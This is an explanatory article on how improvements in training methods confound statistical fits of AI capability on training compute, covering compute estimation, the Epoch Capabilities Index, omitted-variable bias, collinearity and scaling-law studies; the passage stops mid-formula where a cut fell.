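# Algorithmic progress as a confounder in fits of AI capability on training compute

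## Training compute, capability scores and efficiency gains

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Researchers study this relationship by collecting models with known training compute and some measure of ability, then fitting a curve of ability on compute. Forecasters use such curves to estimate what the next, larger model will be able to do.

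Fits of capability on training compute usually include models from different years. Between 2018 and 2024, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Over the same years, developers found better architectures, data and training recipes, so each unit of compute produced more capability. A newer model therefore tends to have both more compute and better methods, and a single curve fitted to all the models mixes their effects. Better methods are a confounder because they are correlated with compute and also affect capability. A fit that leaves them out attributes their effect to compute.

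Algorithmic progress matters to regulators because some laws use a fixed compute threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, and its developer then takes on extra duties. If methods keep improving, new models trained with exactly that much compute will be more capable each year.

### Counting training compute

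The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one arithmetic step, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP over the whole of training. (A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, is a different quantity with a confusingly similar abbreviation.)

For language models there is a shortcut that needs only two numbers. A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, the words and word fragments into which its developer cuts the training text. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, training compute is roughly

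$$C \approx 6ND.$$

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) credits this approximation to Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). The six is the number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. Predicting a token takes two, because the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, so another four.

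The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act give an example, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is $6 \times (3.8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.3 \times 10^{12})$, or about $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which matches the Commission's figure. Erben and colleagues give about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 405B, some 500 times as much.

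One can also estimate training compute from the number of chips, the hours they ran and how heavily they were used. Another of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 Nvidia H100 chip-hours and $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. That is about $4.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations per chip per second, roughly half the chip's peak rate.

Applying the $6ND$ shortcut to the tokens used in pretraining, the main text-prediction stage, leaves out post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. This hardly matters for Llama 3 405B. Erben and colleagues make an educated guess that its fine-tuning took $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 1% of the pretraining figure. They also cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, so the omission can matter much more for reasoning models. Most developers publish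 no such breakdown, so anyone comparing compute figures across models should check which stages they cover.

### Why compute goes on a logarithmic axis

The 231 language models that Ho and colleagues analysed in 2024 span more than eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute, so the largest run used over a hundred million times as much compute as the smallest. On a linear axis, nearly every model would be crowded near zero. A logarithmic axis spreads them out by giving each factor of ten the same width.

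The choice also reflects how compute pays off. What seems to count is the ratio by which compute grows, and much less the absolute number of FLOP added. In a later study, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many models on one capability scale and found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

$$\text{capability} = k \ln C + b.$$

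Here $k$ is the slope, which measures the return on extra compute, and $b$ reflects the quality of the methods, so a model with a higher $b$ reaches the same capability with less compute. The average value of $k$ is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds $0.168 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.39 units, a bit over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the capability scale. The gain is the same from $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP as from $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$, although the second step takes a hundred times as many additional operations.

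### Pretraining loss

Studies in this field use two kinds of outcome. One is pretraining loss, the average error of a base model (a model before post-training) in predicting text it has not seen. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The error at each position in the text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of these errors over all positions. For example, if the model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens it had to predict, the errors are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is 1.39. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, here 4, which means that the model's uncertainty was on average about the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity.

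Loss falls with scale in a regular way. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, and on which Ho and colleagues built their 2024 analysis, is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the errors from using a finite model and a finite dataset, and they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

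Developers have recently begun to use loss publicly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for AI companies and published OpenAI's figures. They cover 13 base models, which OpenAI scored on one fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The 13 scores are comparable because the test text is fixed. Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and different training data yield different scores. For example, a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each prediction harder, which raises loss per token even if the model is just as good.

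Loss also does not reflect reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. During that stage of training, models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

### Benchmark scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The other kind of outcome is a score from 0% to 100% on a benchmark, which is a set of questions or tasks. Benchmarks test the finished model, including its post-training, which is closer to what users and regulators care about. However, they can't clearly separate a bad model from a much worse one when both score near 0%, or a good model from a much better one when both score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, notes that models now improve so quickly that they spend very little time in the informative middle range of any one benchmark.

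Epoch's remedy is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is then

$$\text{score} = \text{sigmoid}\big(\text{slope} \times (\text{capability} - \text{difficulty})\big),$$

where the sigmoid is an S-shaped function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope fixes how sharply the score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4: ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with a slope of 0.08. For a model with an ECI of 150, the ARC-AGI calculation is $0.21 \times 4.6 \approx 0.97$, and the sigmoid of that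 is 72%. On WeirdML the same model should get 59%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

The fit estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce all the observed scores. If models A and B both have scores on one benchmark, and B and C on another, A and C can be compared through B. The 2025 paper used least squares on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks; the current index uses a Bayesian fit, which also gives each model a range of uncertainty.

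The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI advises readers to compare differences between models and ignore the absolute values. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The capability units in the 2025 paper, including the 0.39 above, come from an earlier scaling on which GPT-5 stands at 2.65, so they are not ECI points.

Epoch calculates the index from benchmark scores alone, without compute figures or release dates. This makes the index especially useful for separating the effects of compute and methods. If Epoch had assumed that capability grows with compute, later fits of the index on compute would partly reproduce that assumption.

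A single number seems mostly good enough to summarize a model's capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and still 0.68 between benchmarks from different subject areas. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which inflates its score.

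Benchmark scores can improve even when loss does not. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity, the ECI rises 52% as fast as it does at the frontier of all open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. If it does, roughly half of recent benchmark progress would not show up in studies that measure loss, so we should not expect those studies to agree with benchmark-based ones on how much methods have improved.

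### Expressing better methods as extra compute

Algorithmic progress means any change in method, data or training recipe that gives the same capability for less training compute. It includes cleaner training text and better ways to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. The 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues improved on the earlier rule for this division. Ho and colleagues calculate that this improvement alone cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time.

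Such a factor is called a compute-equivalent gain, the number by which an older method's compute must be multiplied to match a newer method's performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) formally defines the gain of a new method A′ over an old method A as a function $f(C)$ such that A′ with compute $C/f(C)$ performs as well as A with compute $C$. If $f(C)$ is 2, the new method needs half as much compute for the same performance.

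Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain, which is written $m$ here:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = C \times m.$$

Suppose a recipe from 2025 has a gain of 4 over a recipe from 2023. A model trained with the 2025 recipe on $10^{25}$ FLOP then has an effective compute of $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, because the 2023 recipe would have needed that much to match it. Effective compute is defined only relative to a reference recipe, and the same model would have a larger effective compute relative to a recipe from 2020.

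In the straight-line formula, multiplying compute by $m$ adds $k \ln m$ to capability. Better methods act like a multiplication of compute, so they raise the whole line without changing its slope. A rise of $\Delta b$ in the line is equivalent to multiplying compute by $e^{\Delta b/k}$. With $k$ at 0.168, a new method that adds 0.1 units of capability at equal compute has an efficiency gain of about 1.8.

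Efficiency gains often vary with scale, although the analysis so far assumes they don't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers for mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each token. The design might be worth a factor of 1.1 at $10^{20}$ FLOP and a factor of 4 at $10^{25}$. A gain like this changes the slope of the line as well as its height, and quoting it without its scale is of little use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that such gains can seem to grow over the years because developers move to larger runs, even when the underlying comparison between two methods has not changed. The *Rosetta Stone* paper assumes equal gains at all scales because it lacks the data to test alternatives.

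### Fits within one recipe and fits across many

To derive a scaling law in the strict sense, a developer trains models of different sizes with the same architecture, kind of data and procedure, then fits a curve to the results. Because the methods stay fixed, the slope measures the effect of compute.

A pooled fit uses whatever models are available, from several years or several developers. Suppose it includes two models that use the recipes from the example above, one from 2023 with $10^{24}$ FLOP and one from 2025 with $10^{25}$ FLOP and an efficiency gain of 4. Training compute rose by one order of magnitude, but effective compute rose 40-fold, or 1.6 orders of magnitude. On a chart of capability against training compute, a line through the two points is therefore 1.6 times as steep as the line for either recipe alone. Using that line to predict the effect of another tenfold increase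 in compute, with no change of method, would overestimate the improvement. In a real dataset, the size of the error depends on how closely compute and methods moved together.

Ho and colleagues designed their 2025 study around this problem, which they call "quite common" in attempts to measure algorithmic progress. They estimated $k$ only within families of models that share a recipe, then used that slope to work out $b$ for everything else. The sample was very small because only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta, with four models each. The slopes were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. They could not explain the low figure for LLaMA 3.1 and were suspicious of it, but kept it in the average because they had no strong reason to drop it. That choice matters a good deal, because a lower slope attributes less of the observed improvement to compute and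 more to methods.

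## How pooling models from different years distorts the compute slope

A simple model of capability is enough to work out how large the error in a pooled slope is.

### The omitted-variable formula

Let $x$ be the base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute, so that adding 1 to $x$ means ten times the compute, and let $t$ be its release date in years. Suppose that better methods multiply the value of each FLOP by the same factor every year, and write $g$ for the base-10 logarithm of that factor. The model's effective compute, in orders of magnitude, is then $x + gt$, and its score is

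$$S = a + b(x + gt).$$

The slope $b$ is the number of points a tenfold increase in compute adds when methods stay fixed. Real scores scatter around this line, but scatter unrelated to compute and date only makes the estimates noisier.

Now suppose a researcher leaves out the date and fits $S$ on $x$ alone. The least-squares slope is the covariance of $S$ and $x$ divided by the variance of $x$. Substituting the formula for $S$ gives

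$$\hat{b} = \frac{\text{cov}(S,x)}{\text{var}(x)} = b + bg\,\frac{\text{cov}(x,t)}{\text{var}(x)} = b(1 + g\delta), \qquad \delta = \frac{\text{cov}(x,t)}{\text{var}(x)}.$$

The quantity $\delta$ is how many years later, on average, a model with ten times the compute came out. The error $bg\delta$ is the number of points that better methods added over those years.

This is a special case of the omitted-variable bias formula from econometrics. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) compares a "long" regression, which includes all the relevant variables, with a "short" one that omits some. The short coefficient equals the long one plus the omitted variable's effect multiplied by its slope when regressed on the included variable. Another textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), stresses that the result is pure linear algebra. It therefore holds exactly in any sample,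 whether or not the long regression has a causal interpretation.

The bias disappears if methods don't improve ($g = 0$) or if compute and date are uncorrelated ($\delta = 0$). It can also change sign. If a dataset consists mostly of large older models and small recent ones, $\delta$ is negative and the pooled line is too flat. So it isn't safe to assume that a pooled slope is too steep without checking which models are in the pool. (Differences between developers can bias the slope in the same way, if the more skilled ones also use more compute.)

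### A worked example

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year (0.60 orders of magnitude), close to the 4.1-fold growth that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses for notable models. Suppose also that methods improve threefold a year (0.48 orders of magnitude), near the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from pretraining loss. Let $b$ be 10 points per tenfold increase in compute.

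Consider a dataset with only frontier models, meaning the largest model at each date. All of them lie on the compute trend, so a model with ten times the compute comes out $1/0.60$, or about 1.7, years later. The estimated slope is

$$10 \times \left(1 + \frac{0.48}{0.60}\right) = 18.$$

Eight of those 18 points come from better methods.

The answer changes if the dataset is broader, covering four years of models with evenly spread release dates, and compute varies around the trend at each date with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The variance of the dates is then $4^2/12 = 1.33$. The covariance of compute and date is $0.60 \times 1.33 = 0.80$, and the variance of compute is $0.60^2 \times 1.33 + 1 = 1.48$. So $\delta$ is $0.80/1.48 = 0.54$ years, and the slope is $10 \times (1 + 0.48 \times 0.54)$, or about 12.6.

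The bias fell from 80% in one dataset to 26% in the other, although compute and methods improved at the same rates in both. Two careful studies could therefore produce quite different estimates of the returns on compute only because they included different models.

The bias seems to show up in real data too. In the *Rosetta Stone* study, Ho and colleagues fitted a single line to all the models with compute estimates, to check their method of using only models that share a recipe. The pooled slope was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.24), 31% steeper than the within-family average of 0.168. They had expected both this bias and the lower estimate of algorithmic progress that results from it. The estimated yearly efficiency gain at the capability frontier dropped from about sixfold to 2.7-fold.

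However, this comparison depends heavily on the suspiciously low slope for LLaMA 3.1. Without it, the family average would be 0.19, at the bottom edge of the pooled interval, and the pooled slope would be only about 16% steeper than that average.

### What the pooled line predicts

Suppose a developer trains a model today with the compute that frontier models used three years ago. The frontier-only line predicts that it will score the same as a frontier model from that time. But three years of improvements in methods have the same effect as $3 \times 0.48 = 1.44$ orders of magnitude more compute, so the new model scores about 14 points above the line.

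Suppose the same developer trains a second model in the same year, with the same methods and ten times the compute. It scores 10 points higher than the first model, while the frontier-only line predicts a gain of 18.

The table compares the true changes with what the frontier-only line (slope 18) and the line through the broader pool (slope 12.6) predict.

| Change | True gain in points | Frontier-only line | Broader pool |
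|---|---|---|---|
| One year at the frontier, both trends continue | 10.8 | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| Ten times the compute, same date and methods | 10 | 18 | 12.6 |
| One year later, same compute | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| One year at the frontier, compute growth slows to twofold, methods still improve threefold | 7.8 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The frontier-only line forecasts the next frontier model perfectly as long as both trends continue, because each extra order of magnitude of compute still comes with the usual 1.7 years of better methods. The slope of 18 is nevertheless wrong as a measure of the effect of compute. *multiColl* (2019), an article on software for detecting correlated explanatory variables, states that such correlation does not harm prediction if new data keep the same linear relationship among the variables. Accurate forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a pooled slope measures the return on compute.

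The forecasts go wrong once the relationship breaks, as in the table's last row. Setting a compute threshold also requires knowing how capable a model trained with a given number of FLOP will be at a given date, but the pooled line predicts the same capability for every date.

The broader pool does worse at forecasting the frontier, even though its slope is closer to the true compute slope. Many of its models differ in compute for reasons unrelated to date, so its slope reflects only part of the improvement in methods that comes with the next frontier model. No single pooled slope works for both estimating the effect of compute and forecasting the frontier.

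### Why compute and date are hard to separate

The obvious remedy is to include release date in the fit. This works only if compute and date don't move in lockstep, and in the frontier-only dataset they do. Scores there rise by 10.8 points a year, and the fit has to recover two unknowns, $b$ and $g$, from that one number. Every pair that satisfies

$$b(0.60 + g) = 10.8$$

fits equally well. The true pair is 10 points per tenfold compute and a threefold yearly improvement in methods. But 15 points and a 1.3-fold improvement would fit just as well, and so would 6 points and a 16-fold improvement. Adding more frontier models would not help, because they would all lie on the same trend. Statisticians call this problem collinearity.

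Only models that are off the trend, either large and old or small and new, can separate the effect of compute from the effect of recent methods, because they have much of one without much of the other. For instance, a new model trained with the frontier compute of three years ago should score about 5 points above the frontier model of that time if $b$ is 15, and about 22 points above it if $b$ is 6.

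Small new models are common, but developers train many of them on the outputs of larger models, so their own training compute understates what went into them. Large old models are much rarer because few early researchers had the compute. A fit has to fill this gap in the data with assumptions. The trend Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 implies that better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. They found no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain in their dataset, and they list the correlation between scaling and better methods among the study's limitations.

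When the fit includes date, the estimate of the compute slope $b$ depends only on the variation in compute that date doesn't explain, so it becomes less precise as compute and date become more collinear. In the broader pool above, that variation has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If it were only 0.2 orders of magnitude, the standard error of $b$ would be five times as large, and restoring the original precision would take 25 times as many models.

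Sample size therefore matters as much as the correlation. In *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results*, van der Lubbe (2026) simulated 1,000 datasets for each of many combinations of sample size and correlation. Applied researchers often rely on a fixed cut-off, such as 4 or 10, for the variance inflation factor, the factor by which correlation among the explanatory variables multiplies the variance of a coefficient. The simulations suggest that even modest values can cause problems in small studies, while extreme values may be harmless in large ones. In the example, the factor is about 1.5 for the broader pool and 13 if the spread falls to 0.2, and 13 would be a serious problem with a few dozen models.

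Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, had related difficulties with an early fit that included both year and compute. They had 124 image-classification models and also tried to estimate the effect of the amount of training data. Several quite different sets of parameters fitted about equally well. When they refitted the model to resampled versions of the dataset, about 5% of the samples gave unrealistic values for the effect of training data. They then added priors, which pull the parameters toward zero unless the data support other values. This is a reasonable fix, but where the data can't distinguish between two explanations, the result depends on the prior.

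### Constant trends and a compute slowdown

Another way to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods is to make an assumption about where better methods come from. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this, measuring capability by the time horizon that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses for software tasks. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a roughly constant rate.

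Two constant growth rates can't reveal what would happen if compute growth slowed, because the data contain no slowdown. Perhaps methods would keep improving at the old pace, or perhaps they would slow down too. Whitfill and colleagues settle this by assumption, with a model in two parts. The time horizon $Y$ depends on effective compute, which is training compute $C$ times an efficiency multiplier $A$:

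$$Y = F(AC).$$

The multiplier grows because developers run experiments, which use an amount of compute $E$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the return on experimental compute, and $\beta$ reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

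$$\gamma\left(\text{growth of } C + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\text{growth of } E\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage increase in time horizon from a 1% increase in training compute with methods held fixed. If training and experimental compute keep constant shares of the total, halving the growth of total compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

In this model, better methods are partly a result of compute growth, which makes them a mediator as well as a confounder. If compute growth halves and progress in methods halves with it, the true yearly gain is 5.4 points, as the frontier-only line in the worked example predicts. That line's slope of 18 would then be right for the combined effect of an industry-wide slowdown, but it would still be wrong for comparing two models of the same date, because a developer can't improve its methods just by making one training run larger.

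The effect of a compute slowdown also depends on which kind of compute slows. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI. With that value, halving the growth of training compute while experimental compute grows as before would cut time-horizon growth by only about a quarter.

The assumption leaves out human researchers and rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress accelerates without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that it is contestable. When they add researchers to the model and let staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so the result is not very sensitive to human labour, at least with the parameters they use. But if AI systems take over much of the research, the effective amount of labour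 could grow far faster than staff numbers ever did.

The model implies that $\gamma$ is constant. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where methods are nearly fixed, the logarithm of the time horizon should therefore rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope, $\gamma$, for both. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own intercept. Adjusting for models that divided compute inefficiently between parameters and data raised this to 95%. The estimated $\gamma$ is about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

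This is useful evidence about the compute slope, but it doesn't test whether experimental compute drives progress in methods, which is the assumption the slowdown forecast depends on. Most of the time horizons are also estimated indirectly from benchmark scores, and returns show signs of diminishing at the top end.

Dividing the growth of the time horizon by the $\gamma$ from the model families gives the growth of effective compute. Subtracting the growth of training compute leaves about 3.5-fold a year from progress in methods. Even this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

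Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of assumption. OpenAI's spending projections at the time implied that its compute growth would slow from about 2028. Under the model, this slowdown would delay a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. For a success rate of 80%, the delay would be seven years. The delays would be shorter if methods improved independently of compute.

### Errors in the compute estimates

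The calculations so far treat training compute as known exactly, but for many models it is a rough estimate. When Erdil and Besiroglu estimated compute from training time and chip speed, they often had to assume that the chips ran at 30% of their peak rate. If a run actually achieved 50%, this underestimates its compute by 40%, or about 0.2 orders of magnitude.

Random errors of this kind flatten the slope. Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, set out the standard result before turning to their own subject, measures of political traits. If the errors are independent of everything else, the fit multiplies the true slope by

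$$\frac{\text{variance of true compute}}{\text{variance of true compute} + \text{variance of the errors}}.$$

When the fit also includes a variable correlated with compute, such as date, both compute variances in this fraction shrink to the part that variable doesn't explain. The variance of the errors stays the same, so the flattening gets worse.

Suppose the compute estimates in the worked example are typically off by a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. Without date in the fit, the slope for the broader pool falls from 12.6 to 11.9, which happens to offset a little of the confounding. With date in the fit, the slope falls from the correct 10 to 9.2, and it would fall to 7.4 if compute at each date varied by only half an order of magnitude instead of one.

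When the recorded compute figures are noisy, the fit attributes some of compute's effect to date, because a model's date helps predict its true compute. In the last case, methods would seem to improve 7.3-fold a year instead of threefold. So a fit that includes date can badly overestimate algorithmic progress, even with a large sample and unbiased compute estimates.

Errors in recorded compute that drift over time bias the estimate of algorithmic progress. For example, if recorded compute omits post-training and post-training takes up a growing share of the total, the figures for recent models are too low, and the fit attributes the missing compute to better methods. If the shortfall grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, a true threefold annual improvement would look like a 3.8-fold one.

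Errors in the compute estimates for a few frontier models can also matter a lot. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Few companies disclose the parameters and training tokens of their large proprietary models, so they used an outside website's estimates for 16 models, including GPT-4.5, at about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

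The fit predicts the log-odds of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The log-odds are the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Between Llama 2 70B, the top model early in the period, and GPT-4.5, the top model at the end, the log-odds rose by 2.5. The fit attributes 2.9 to compute, which is more than the entire rise. But if the estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute were ten times too high, the contribution of compute would fall to about 2.1 at the same slope, and other factors would have to explain the rest of the rise.

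Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without the 16 models, and compute remained the largest contributor to progress at the frontier. The top model is then DeepSeek V3, at about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and compute contributes 1.5. This supports their qualitative conclusion, but not the claim that compute explains everything.

### A shifted line or a steeper one

The formula for $S$ assumes that better methods only shift the line, but gains that grow with scale would also make it steeper. Suppose an old method gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a new one gains 12, and the two perform equally at $10^{22}$ FLOP. At $10^{24}$ FLOP the new method is 4 points ahead, and the old one would need 2.5 times as much compute to match it. At $10^{26}$ FLOP the new method is 8 points ahead, and the old one would need 6.3 times as much.

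If the line gets steeper over time, there is no single $g$ to estimate. A pooled slope would then mix the returns from different periods, in addition to the bias from leaving out date. A fit that includes date but assumes a constant slope would also be wrong, because it could attribute gains that appear only at larger scale to the passage of time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that such scale-dependent gains account for much of the measured progress up to 2023.

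Mertens and colleagues tested for a changing slope by estimating it separately for three periods. The slope was 0.64 in the earliest period, 0.77 in the middle one and 0.80 in the latest. The increases were not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that there is no evidence of a meaningful change. But the test was not very powerful. The standard error on the increase between the earliest and latest periods is 0.19, so the data are compatible with anything from a one-third fall in the slope to a rise of more than 80%.

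Earlier data didn't settle the question either. In 2024, Ho and colleagues tested versions of their model in which the scaling exponents changed over time. These predicted held-out results almost as well as their preferred version, in which better methods only shift the curve. Choosing between these versions would require models from the same date trained with very different amounts of compute, and the *Rosetta Stone* dataset has too few of those at the frontier.

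## Fits of scores on compute, and where newer models fall

Several studies fit benchmark scores on training compute and leave out release date. If methods improve, models released after such a fit should tend to score above the curve. Whether they do depends on the benchmark and on how much the methods changed between the earlier and later models.

### One curve for many model families

Researchers usually fit benchmark scores with a sigmoid, as in the ECI, but with compute in place of capability:

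$$\text{score} = \text{sigmoid}(\beta \log C + \alpha).$$

Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, fitted curves like this to public models from different families. Pooling families helps because a single family rarely has more than five sizes, too few for a reliable curve. However, a pooled curve gives every family the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which assumes that the same amount of training compute produces the same capability in every family.

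Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dropped that assumption later the same year. In their model, each family $f$ converts compute into capability $S$ along its own line:

$$S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f.$$

Capability then determines the score on any task through a sigmoid that all families share. So two families can differ in how much they gain from extra compute ($\theta_f$) and in where they start ($\nu_f$), but at equal capability they should have equal task scores.

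To measure capability, they collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis to find the few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the variation between models. The first combination captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. Within families that had a consistent recipe, the first combination rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, estimated as $6ND$, with an $R^2$ above 0.9.

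This set-up also gives a way to compare families. If $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept for the Llama 2 family on some task, and $P$ is another model's capability on that task, then the compute Llama 2 would have needed to match it is

$$\log C_{\text{Llama 2}} = \frac{P - b}{w}.$$

This is effective compute with Llama 2 as the reference recipe. On a plot of capability against actual compute, most models followed a clear pattern, but Microsoft's Phi models were well above it. Ruan and colleagues think this is probably because other models generated part of Phi's training data, and Phi's compute total doesn't include what they used to do so.

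They tested the approach by fitting it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B ($8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP) and predicting the scores of the 30 larger ones. The test tasks included word unscrambling and questions in Persian, where earlier work had reported sudden jumps in ability. The capability measure gave accurate predictions, while raw training compute gave a much larger mean squared error and also fitted the smaller models worse. The researchers attribute this to differences in efficiency between model families.

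They also published their fitted curves in May 2024, before the next models came out. By September the curves could be checked against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B, and the predictions held up well.

The inputs to these predictions were the new models' scores on other benchmarks, as Ruan and colleagues clarified in a revision of the paper. Any improvement in methods had already raised those scores, so the result isn't evidence that compute predicts the scores of later models. The test shows that a model's results on common benchmarks predict its results on harder ones. It can't show what a new family will achieve with a given number of FLOP, because $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are unknown until the developer has trained and tested some of the family's models.

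Later work suggests that the differences in efficiency are very large. In one version of their analysis of 809 models, Mertens and colleagues found a 186-fold gap in compute efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that ignoring differences between model families simplifies a scaling law but can worsen its predictions.

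Predictions can also miss when all the models are trained the same way. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used only Pythia, a family of open models with a single training recipe. It fitted success rates on grade-school mathematics problems to compute, then tried to predict the result of the training run that used the most compute from runs that used less. The forecasts were reliable only if the fit included runs within about two orders of magnitude of the target. Even then, the relative error in the negative logarithm of the success rate levelled off at around 10% for a single attempt per problem. A pooled fit that extrapolates further than this would probably be inaccurate even if training methods had not changed.

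### The best scores at each level of compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of a compute-only curve on later models. It comb-ined about 5,000 existing evaluations with more than 2,000 new ones, covering models from 2022 to 2026. Most came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. The main analysis uses the leaderboard's second version, which had six benchmarks.

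They ask what a developer can reasonably hope to achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. The average would be a poor answer because the leaderboard is full of weak experiments by hobbyists and small teams. The maximum would also be poor, since it tends to rise as more people submit models, and one suspicious entry can set it. For example, Benchmaxx, a model built on Llama 3.2 1B, scored 83% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36%.

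So Zhang and colleagues estimate the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute fall below. They call this the capability boundary and give it the form

$$q(z) = y_0 + L \,\text{sigmoid}(a + \beta z),$$

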